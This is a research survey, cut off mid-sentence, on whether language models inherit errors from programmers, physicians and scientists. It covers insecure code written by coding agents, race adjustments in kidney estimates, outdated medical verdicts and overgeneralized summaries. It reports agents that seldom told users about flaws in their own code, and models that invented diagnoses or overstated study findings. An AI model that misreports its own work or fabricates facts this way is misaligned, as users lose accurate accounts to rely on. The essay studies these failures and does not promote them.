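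In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested seven models, mostly smaller or older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 500 short requests each. Their checker found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. For 1,055 findings, it also produced an input that would trigger the fault. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the checker, so these figures need some caution. The most typical error was a line of C that reserves memory for *n* numbers without checking whether *n* multiplied by the size of each number is too large for the computer to represent. The checker assumed 32-bit arithmetic, but the same multiplication would often be harmless on a 64-bit machine.

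### Different models, the same mistakes

All seven of Blain and Noiseux's models left out that check at least some of the time. The researchers suggest that the models learned to do so from public C code, which they say overwhelmingly omits it. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often public C code omits the check.

The six models in Wu and colleagues' study tended to fail on the same tasks. None of them produced working, secure code on 252 of the 450 tasks. If they had failed independently, the expected number would be roughly 107, or 24%, based on multiplying their failure rates. All six succeeded on 19 tasks, while the expected number under independence is less than one.

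Some of this overlap must come from the tasks, since a hard task is hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older model from software engineering to show what follows if one AI system writes code and another reviews it. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the writer leaves a flaw in task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. Even if the two err independently on each individual task, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

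$$P_{\text{escape}}=\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

Suppose that each system fails on 10% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and that half the tasks are hard. Then (0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 25% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. Multiplying the two systems' average failure rates gives only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, because it leaves out the covariance, which adds the other 9 points.

Ghanem hypothesizes that models trained on the same public code have a larger covariance, because one model tends to write patterns that another tends to treat as normal. Human programmers have the same problem to some degree. Knight and Leveson had people independently write 27 programs from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem reports that two repetitions of this experiment with coding agents in 2026 also found many shared failures.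 One of them, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), found that combining several programs by vote was still more reliable on average than using a single one.

Correlated failures therefore can't prove that models learned their mistakes from the same text, but they do limit the value of asking a second model. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six models succeeded on only 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model.

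### How neighboring code changes what an agent writes

Most professional programming adds to existing code, which may be insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code. This controlled experiment tests the effect of the text a model reads while working, rather than the text it learned from.

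In the more realistic half of the study, the researchers took 20 known memory vulnerabilities from five widely used C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. They removed the code at the site of each vulnerability and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description. Code elsewhere in the project did something similar, and it included the necessary safety check in one version of the task but not in the other. The agent succeeded if the project built successfully and an input known to trigger the original vulnerability no longer did.

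All five agents did worse with insecure code nearby, with success rates 25 to 49 percentage points lower (35.4 on average). GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one task, it read similar code in another file before writing its own, and it included the safety check only when that code had it.

The other half of the study had 96 tasks in which three agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones. The agents did not need the finished applications, so Sun and colleagues also tested them without any. On average, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure applications nearby than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure ones. Finished applications whose flaws could not occur in the new one made little consistent difference. The agents seem to have picked up particular patterns from the surrounding code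 rather than become careless in general.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap, as did a general instruction to follow good security practice. With the general instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the nearby code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure nearby code. The agents apparently relied less on all the existing code, secure or not.

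An earlier experiment found much less copying. *SoK* (2025) showed models one function at a time from a set of 200 vulnerable ones and reported that they mostly did not reproduce the vulnerability. Models that saw the repaired version did no better than those that saw the flawed one. The two results may be compatible, because a single example in a prompt has little influence on the code a model writes, while an agent completing part of a large project has to write code that fits the existing code. In Sun and colleagues' web tasks, five neighbors had a larger effect than one.

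The same agent did both versions of each task, so neither a lack of ability nor post-training can explain the difference in results. But the experiment did not vary what the agents had learned. It shows that they follow the conventions of the project they are working in, as one would expect of models trained to continue a document in the way it began. If most public projects are insecure in some respect, this tendency would lead even a model that can avoid the flaw to reproduce it.

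### What a model knows and what it does by default

A model's *knowledge* of security is what it can state or recognize when asked, while its *default practice* is what it does when nobody mentions security. The two can differ widely, as they do in a programmer who would pass an exam on SQL injection but builds queries by joining strings when busy.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured knowledge of secure coding separately from its practice. They turned 456 rules from two catalogs of secure coding into 6,382 questions about what each rule requires, why it matters and when it applies. Four systems averaged between 86% and 97% on the different sets of rules. One of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, then wrote working code for 84.9% of a set of short programming tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 60.5%. For complete web applications, the figures were 52.6% and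 34.2%. Answering questions with fixed answers is easier than writing a program, so the gap between the scores has no exact meaning. Knowledge did seem to help, since across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions also tended to write working, secure code for the short tasks more often (rank correlation 0.71).

Asking a model about its own code is more revealing. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. Blain and Noiseux did the same with 89 programs with proven flaws, and the models recognized 70 as vulnerable. This second test included only vulnerable programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger because they did not count general warnings.

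The agents rarely mentioned a problem when they were not asked for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did. When asked why they had written the code that way, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. The controlled comparison supports this explanation, although a model's account of its own reasons is normally weak evidence.

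AI systems can also find flaws in other people's code. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fully automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source software. Sun and colleagues note that models have become better at finding, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities, but all five agents they tested wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

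### Would mentioning security be enough?

An agent may neglect security because the specification never mentions it, and a human programmer might do the same. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of any plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, original instructions | With the added sentence |
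|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence had little effect on how often the code worked. For three of the models, a substantial part of the failures occurred because the instructions didn't mention security, and those models were already able to write more secure code. But even GPT-5.6-Sol still fell short on more than half of the tasks.

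Older or smaller models gained less from similar instructions in some other tests. A reminder can only help a model use what it already knows and is able to apply. Blain and Noiseux tried a security instruction with five models on 50 requests, and the share of vulnerable answers fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The memory errors hardly changed. In Patir and colleagues' short tasks, a reminder raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's share of working and secure answers from 60.5% to 72.3%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-14B's only from 41.2% to 42.9%.

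Some of the remaining failures have less to do with habit. Wu and colleagues found that models did best where the defence was a local check, such as a memory limit, and worst where it depended on an unwritten policy. In a task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, all six agents let users make the server read files from anywhere on its disk. The official fix limits reading to one folder. An agent could hardly have known which folder, though it might have suspected that some limit was needed. Failures like this are weak evidence of an inherited blind spot, because a careful newcomer would lack the same information.

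The agents' failure on a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, is harder to excuse. They had to restore a few lines that define a password setting. All six labeled the password like the ordinary settings around it, so the tool printed it in its reports. The original programmers had made the same mistake. None of the agents remarked that the value was a password, although nobody should need a specification to know that passwords are secret.

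### Changing the code that models learn from

The fourth test requires changing the training text, and the experiments that do this are much smaller. Xia and Alalfi trained the same small model, CodeT5, once on all 113,811 of their Python functions and once on the 106,846 that their security checker had not flagged. They then asked both versions for a function that looks up a user in a database. The version trained on all the functions wrote code that inserted the username directly into the query, while the version trained on the filtered set used placeholders. This is the change to expect if models inherit programmers' blind spots, but it is a single example, and both functions needed corrections before they would run. Most of the other outputs were too broken to judge, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

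*Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) tested the same idea on a much larger scale. The researchers trained one model on a full set of Python functions and another on the same set without the low-quality ones, then had each write 551,000 functions. The second model's code was about as likely to work, and 2.16% of it was low quality, significantly less than the first model's. This is good evidence that faults in training code cause faults in a model's code. However, low quality includes more than security flaws, and both experiments changed only a later round of training on models that had already learned from other code.

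Patir and colleagues tested SafeCoder, a method that trains a model further on pairs of secure and insecure programs. After this training, Qwen2.5-14B's scores on the security questions stayed within a point of their earlier level, but its share of working and secure web applications rose from 3.8% to 8.4%. The training made almost no difference on the short tasks. A model's practice can evidently improve without a measurable gain in knowledge, though part of the improvement came from more of the applications working.

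Post-training remains a serious alternative to inheritance as an explanation for the frontier agents' insecure code. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents neglect security because developers train them to pass tests, and most tests check only whether code works. Such training would reward programmers' old habit of neglecting security even if the pretraining text contained no insecure code. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to vary the pretraining code and the post-training tests independently, then give the resulting agents the same tasks.

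## Physicians: reversed verdicts and discredited beliefs about race

Changes in medical advice are unusually well documented. Medical societies replace their guidelines every few years, and the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. Researchers can therefore look up what physicians used to recommend, when they stopped, and what they recommend now.

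These records provide much of what the first two tests of inheritance require, which is knowledge of the truth and a measurement of the profession's error. The later verdict also comes from the profession, so it isn't fully independent, but it usually rests on more evidence. A model that repeats a verdict physicians have since withdrawn may have inherited an error from the profession's past. The training text will often contain the correction too, but in fewer documents, because newer findings have had less time to spread.

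### Reviews that changed their verdicts

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built two sets of questions from Cochrane reviews. They collected the abstracts of all reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. A physician and a researcher with a biomedical engineering background checked 100 at random and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct.

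Most of the reviews had no later version. The rest formed 1,535 series, each on a single question, and the verdict changed in 512 of them. Those 512 questions make up the second dataset, MedChangeQA, which pairs the latest verdict on each question with the most recent one that differed from it. The two checkers went through all of its labels by hand.

One of the questions is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies. A 2014 review concluded that probiotics prevent severe cases and deaths, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The 2023 review found evidence of only low to moderate certainty and called for further large trials, so the label changed from "supported" to "not enough information". Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. The new label is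 debatable, though, since low-certainty evidence may still favor one answer.

Eight models answered the questions without access to documents. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three labels. For each label, F1 combines how often a model is right when it uses the label with the share of that label's questions it identifies correctly.

| Model | MedRevQA | MedChangeQA, old verdicts | MedChangeQA, new verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
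|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, and Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did the opposite. The scores are too low to support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. Given the mix of labels, random guessing would score about 33 against either set of verdicts, and no model beat that by more than 4 points. Random guessing would also match the old verdict a third of the time, and the models matched it 32% to 41% of the time.

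Many of the old verdicts were not errors, either. The published label counts imply that 237 questions went from not enough information to a definite verdict, 160 went the other way, and 115 switched between supported and refuted. For example, a 2006 review found very little direct evidence for or against routinely giving malaria drugs to people with sickle cell disease in areas where malaria is common. That uncertain verdict was justified at the time, although a 2019 review found the drugs beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered that physicians do not recommend the drugs, which neither review had concluded. The 275 questions in the last two groups, on which physicians gave up a definite verdict, are a better test of inheritance, but the main scores combine them with the others.

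Vladika and colleagues also looked for the old verdicts in Dolma, the public collection of training data that OLMo 2 learned from. The name of Cochrane's journal appears in it 144,493 times. The researchers searched it for the title of every review in MedRevQA, and older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones. This fits their finding that five models' average score was lower on reviews from every year after 2016 than on reviews from any earlier year. All the models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff can explain only the end of this decline. But a count of titles doesn't show which conclusion a document repeated, and OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the new verdicts.

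As a remedy, the researchers tried searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each question in MedChangeQA and adding the first abstract it returned to the prompt. This raised five models' scores on the new verdicts by 3 to 16 points, though none scored above 42.2. They also suggest ranking search results by date and quality, continuing to train models on newer text, and editing or removing individual facts in a model.

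### When the question is about an old guideline

A later study seems to contradict this one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that models recalled superseded guidelines much worse than current ones.

Guan and colleagues built their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, from successive guidelines by the same organization on the same topic. They had language models link the versions, extract 721 changes in recommendations and write a question about each change. Most questions describe a patient, and all of them name a guideline and its year. The possible answers are the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible alternatives and "I don't know". In one question, a Korean woman has a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver. She isn't obese under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's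 2022 guideline, because her index is below 25. The 2024 guideline adds waist size and damage to health to the criteria, so she has clinical obesity under that version.

When the question named the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 70.7% of the time, the older one 15.1%, and the two alternatives together 2.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 54.9%, 25.3% and 14.0%. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question so that the older recommendation became the right answer, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level.

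The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Vladika and colleagues asked models what the evidence supports and counted the answers that matched an old verdict. Guan and colleagues asked what a particular old guideline recommended. A model that had learned both recommendations but not their dates would usually give the new one and sometimes the old one, whichever the question asked for. If GPT-5 ignored the year completely, it would choose the older recommendation 15% of the time. Its accuracy on old guidelines would then be about a fifth of its accuracy on new ones, even though it had learned both. The actual gap was smaller. In one comparison, GPT-5 answered correctly for 79.7% of the newer guidelines and 37.7% of the older ones, so the year did have some effect.

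Another experiment supports this explanation. For each year from 2000 to 2026, Guan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a recommendation according to the latest guideline at the time. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed no recognizable pattern.

TempoMed-Bench is better evidence of inheritance than MedChangeQA, because GPT-5 chose the superseded recommendation five times as often as both alternatives combined. The test's design may explain part of this gap, since a recommendation that physicians once made is likely to look more plausible than a wrong answer that a language model invented. Accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. Like Vladika and colleagues, Guan and colleagues suspect that newer knowledge appears less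 often in the training text.

Search tools again helped only partly, with effects on accuracy for the newer guidelines ranging from a drop of 3.2 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other documents, and Guan and colleagues think conflicts among them led it to the wrong answer.

### The kidney formula

Some of the ideas that medicine has discarded concern race. The best-documented case is a formula that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, which healthy kidneys remove, so a high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are working poorly. The 2009 version of the formula, as Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, has this form:

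$$\text{eGFR}=\mu\,\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\alpha},1\right)^{\beta_1}\max\!\left(\frac{S}{\alpha},1\right)^{\beta_2}\gamma^{\,\text{age}}\;\delta\,[\text{if female}]\;\varepsilon\,[\text{if Black}]$$

Here *S* is the creatinine level, *α* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and the other Greek letters are constants. In 2009 *ε* was 1.159, so a Black patient got an estimate 15.9% higher than a White patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. If the White patient's estimate was 55, the Black patient's was about 64. Physicians generally treat a value that stays below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so only the White patient's estimate would have been low enough.

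In an opinion piece, *What the eGFR race correction teaches us about AI*, Hauben (2026) traces the race adjustment in estimates of kidney function to a 1999 study's assumption about creatinine and muscle mass in Black people. Physicians used these estimates to decide when to refer patients to a specialist and who qualified for a transplant list. In 2021 a working group led by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. According to *Enhancing End Stage Renal Disease Outcome Prediction* (2024), the reasons for the change were that the adjustment lacked a biological basis and risked perpetuating unequal care. Han and colleagues point out that overestimating kidney function can hide how ill a patient is and delay treatment.

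Chatbots were still recommending the old adjustment in 2023. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarizes a test in which physicians asked four commercial models nine questions about race and the body, five times each. Every model gave some answers based on discredited ideas, though often not in all five runs. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race to calculate kidney function and defended this with false claims about muscle mass. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned a Black man or woman, but not when it left race out. All four described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness but correctly rejected the idea that White people have larger brains. We would expect this pattern if post-training had corrected the notorious claims and missed the technical ones.

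Han and colleagues measured the size of the kidney adjustment. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients who differed in age, sex, creatinine level and race, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate each patient's kidney function, and fitted the formula above to the answers. The fitted value of *ε*, which measures how much a model raised its estimates for Black patients, was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

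GPT-4's adjustment is almost exactly the one that physicians used. A general prejudice about health would be unlikely to produce that number, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 learned it from medical text. But GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7 and the 2009 formula's averaged 97.4, so it was not simply calculating the formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted for race even more than physicians had. Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly adjusted for it, perhaps because of its training text or post-training.

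Han and colleagues also found race adjustments in the models' estimates of lung function, where the right answer is less clear. Physicians used to compare a patient's lung function with reference values for the patient's race, while newer equations use an average across races. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) calculates that using the averaged equations amounts to assuming that social conditions cause 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and White Americans. If the true share is different, a model that follows the new equations is also wrong, though in a different way from one that follows the old equations.

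### Pain in newer models

More recent tests have covered other questions, so they can't show whether the kidney adjustment has disappeared. The most thorough is Young and Matthews' own study of pain, another subject on which physicians' errors are well documented. Black and other minority patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than White patients. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study in which half of the White medical trainees accepted false claims that Black and White bodies differ biologically. These trainees also rated a Black patient's pain lower.

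In November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients that were identical except for race and sex. Some versions stated both, and others only hinted at race through a name. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on painkillers. All configurations were given six cases written for the study, and most were also given 50 older cases written by a clinician. The researchers compared every other group with White men, and none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The results also ruled out gaps of a full point in the pain ratings.

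The results on opioids, the strongest painkillers, were less precise. In a smaller first study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Responses also varied much more between models than between patients. Depending on the configuration, the White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated patients differently by race and gender on the same set of clinician-written cases. Models have evidently improved since then, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better training text and how much from post-training. The models in the new study were also mostly small or inexpensive. A larger model, GPT-5, gave a similar result in another specialty. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports that GPT-5, working from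 text, showed no significant racial differences in accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small ones.

### Inventing a typical patient

Models do worse when they have to invent a patient. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 short case descriptions of US patients with 18 medical conditions, and compared the patients' race and gender with published statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study, whose prompts were not identical, found an excess of 15 points for GPT-4. In 20 sampled cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described conditions as "more prevalent in" certain groups but included no actual rates.

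Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be describing a typical case rather than a representative one, which would exaggerate even a correct belief. If 60% of people with a disease are women and a model always describes the most typical patient, all of its patients will be women. A low sampling temperature has the same effect, because it makes a model give the most common answer nearly every time. The results for gender fit this explanation, because both models consistently overstated the share of whichever gender has the condition more often.

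Models may also use such associations to fill in missing information. In *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, Sapio (2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up diagnoses in 18% of cases when researchers left out the medical images. The models drew on assumptions about patients' demographic groups to do so.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) examined whether associations like these come from training text. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a public text collection. They then measured how much probability Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile, gave to sentences saying that patients with a certain disease are usually from a certain group. For 15 of the diseases, they could also compare the results with national health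 statistics.

They compared rankings of the groups using Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on seven and disagree on three have a *τ* of 0.4. The models' rankings had a *τ* near zero with the true rates of disease. They usually agreed better with the counts from The Pile, especially for gender.

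The models therefore matched the text somewhat more closely than the world, but still only loosely. In The Pile, White people appeared most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, and Indigenous people came second to last for 86. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost all diseases, and the group they ranked first seldom matched the text. Word counts are also a rough measure, since every mention of white blood cells counts toward White people. Nor do the counts easily explain Docking and colleagues' results, because a model that followed them would produce too many White patients, not too many Black ones. A few statements that a disease is more common in Black people may influence a model more than many passing mentions.

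### Professional error or social stereotype?

A model's mistakes about patients need not come from physicians. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, had ten models match words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to groups of patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores indicate a stereotype, the average for race was 0.61. The models had to assign each word to one group or the other, which may have raised the scores. The test covered 24 topics, including race, religion, weight and occupation. Stereotypes about these are common outside hospitals, and a model could learn them from novels or news reports, so the scores are weak evidence that models inherit stereotypes from physicians.

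The kidney adjustment is much easier to attribute, because it has a specific size and appears mainly in medical writing. False beliefs about skin thickness and pain are in between, because medical trainees have held them and so have many other people.

| Case | Is the truth known independently? | Have physicians made the error? | Do models make the same error? | Does changing the text change it? |
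|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded recommendations | Mostly, since later verdicts rest on more evidence | Sometimes; many old verdicts were reasonable at the time | Weak evidence in MedChangeQA, better in TempoMed-Bench | Unknown |
| Kidney adjustment | Partly, since the profession itself rejected it | Yes, by a factor of 1.159 | GPT-4 almost exactly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more strongly, Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly | Unknown |
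| Undertreatment of pain | Yes, when cases differ only in race | Yes | GPT-2 and GPT-3 did; the 2026 tests found no difference | Unknown |
| Stereotypes about who has a disease | Yes, from health statistics | The studies did not measure this | Models err, but a comparison with physicians is missing | Some indirect evidence |

The indirect evidence in the last row comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 with Meditron, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text. The added text noticeably changed how the model ranked racial groups, but it didn't bring the ranking closer to the true rates of disease. Two common post-training methods barely changed the ranking. But the chat version of Llama 2, which was trained on human ratings, also ranked the groups differently, so medical text is not the only thing that can shift these associations.

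## Scholars and teachers: overstated findings, old archaeology and myths about learning

There is less research on what models pick up from scholars and teachers than from physicians, but it covers some different kinds of error. Scientists often phrase their findings too broadly, which is more a habit of style than a false belief. A model's picture of Neanderthals may depend on which decades of archaeological writing were available for its training. Many teachers believe myths about the brain. Models usually reject these myths when asked about them directly, but often accept them when a teacher wants help with a lesson.

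### Summaries that claim more than the study

A medical abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for changes like this. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. The study counted a text as generalized if it described a result as true of a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), put it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.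 Some of these changes are slight, such as writing that coffee "does not" increase extra heartbeats where the abstract had "did not". The study compared summaries with the original texts, so it measures whether they are faithful, not whether they are true.

The odds of a generalized claim were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained such a claim. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

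| Family | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B 51% | Llama 3.3 70B 89% |
| Claude | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek 46% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models, except ChatGPT-4.5, tended to overgeneralize more. They also treat Claude as an exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts, though its share of overgeneralized summaries doubled between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7. The generations are hard to compare because the researchers used most of the newer models through chat websites with unknown temperature settings. The largest increase was between the two Llama models, which had the same temperature.

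The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with human-written ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of medical research for clinicians. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. This is a large difference in odds, but the share of summaries with such a claim would differ by a smaller factor. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a generalized claim, for example, the models' share would have been about 76%.

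Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the results worse overall. DeepSeek's share on the medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its share fell from 31% to 24%.

### Scientists' habit or training to be helpful?

Scientists often overstate how widely their findings apply. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, reviewed 533 studies from four leading medical journals. In 52.5% of them, at least one claim or recommendation extended beyond the national population studied. Studies with broader claims did not tend to have larger or more international samples, and only about a tenth of them gave reasons why the results might hold elsewhere. In the journal with the highest citation impact, articles with broader conclusions got more citations, which gives researchers some incentive to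 write this way.

The counts for abstracts hint that models copy the habit. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized claim, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. With the simple request, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of the multidisciplinary abstracts, close to the original 88, so nearly all the net increase came from medicine. Perhaps these models wrote up medical trials in the style of science in general, though the multidisciplinary count also had little room to rise.

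Copying scientists can't easily explain the whole effect. The *Journal Watch* writers summarized the same articles without broadening them, and models that presumably learned from much of the same public text differed enormously in how much they overgeneralized. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that post-training contributes, because people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which overgeneralized less than most of the newer models, was still a research preview. This is weak support, since a preview chatbot has also been through post-training. Models may also have learned the habit from press officers and journalists, who have more reason to exaggerate than experts writing for other experts.

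The effect of temperature is also hard to reconcile with simple copying. The odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If overgeneralizing dominated the training text, a low temperature should have made it more common. The drop suggests that the models' most likely wording was often the more careful one. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a summary involves many choices of words, and a single broad sentence was enough for it to count as generalized.

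In a follow-up study of how models interpret broad claims, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. The people and models rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales. For claims about whole categories, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", the ratings differed from laypeople's as follows:

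| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

So scientists in these fields often write sweeping claims but read them skeptically. A model learns from what scientists write, and they may never write down much of their skepticism. If so, the model could inherit the habit of making sweeping claims without the caution. Peters and colleagues also mention that developers may train models to trust scientific sources, and their study can't separate the two explanations.

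When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified form ("XYZ is an effective treatment") in 52% of its answers. Only 6% of the people who made a choice chose it, and most preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek also usually preferred the cautious form, even though it had rated the broad claims as applying more widely than any other group did.

There is good evidence that scientists overgeneralize and that many models do too, but nobody has shown that the models learned this from scientists. Researchers could start by comparing a model's summaries of the same articles before and after post-training. If the pretrained version already broadened the claims, the pretraining text would be the more likely source.

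Language models may now also be influencing how scientists write. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that cautious language in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after researchers began using language models, while assertive language remained stable. This is consistent with models removing caution from the abstracts they help to write, although writing habits may have changed for other reasons. Later models will learn from these abstracts, which will make it harder to tell which errors started with scientists.

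### Neanderthals from the 1960s

In the 19th century, archaeologists saw Neanderthals as crude and primitive. Since the 1950s, many have argued that Neanderthals were more sophisticated, though the subject is still controversial. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, used this history to ask which period's scholarship a model's output most resembled.

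They had GPT-3.5 write 200 paragraphs about a day in the life of a Neanderthal and the image generator DALL-E 3 make 400 pictures of one. Half the requests asked for expert knowledge. They then collected 2,063 abstracts from 1923 to 2023 that mentioned Neanderthals. A third model, CLIP, turned each abstract, paragraph and picture into a list of 512 numbers, with similar content getting similar lists. The distance between two lists *u* and *v* is

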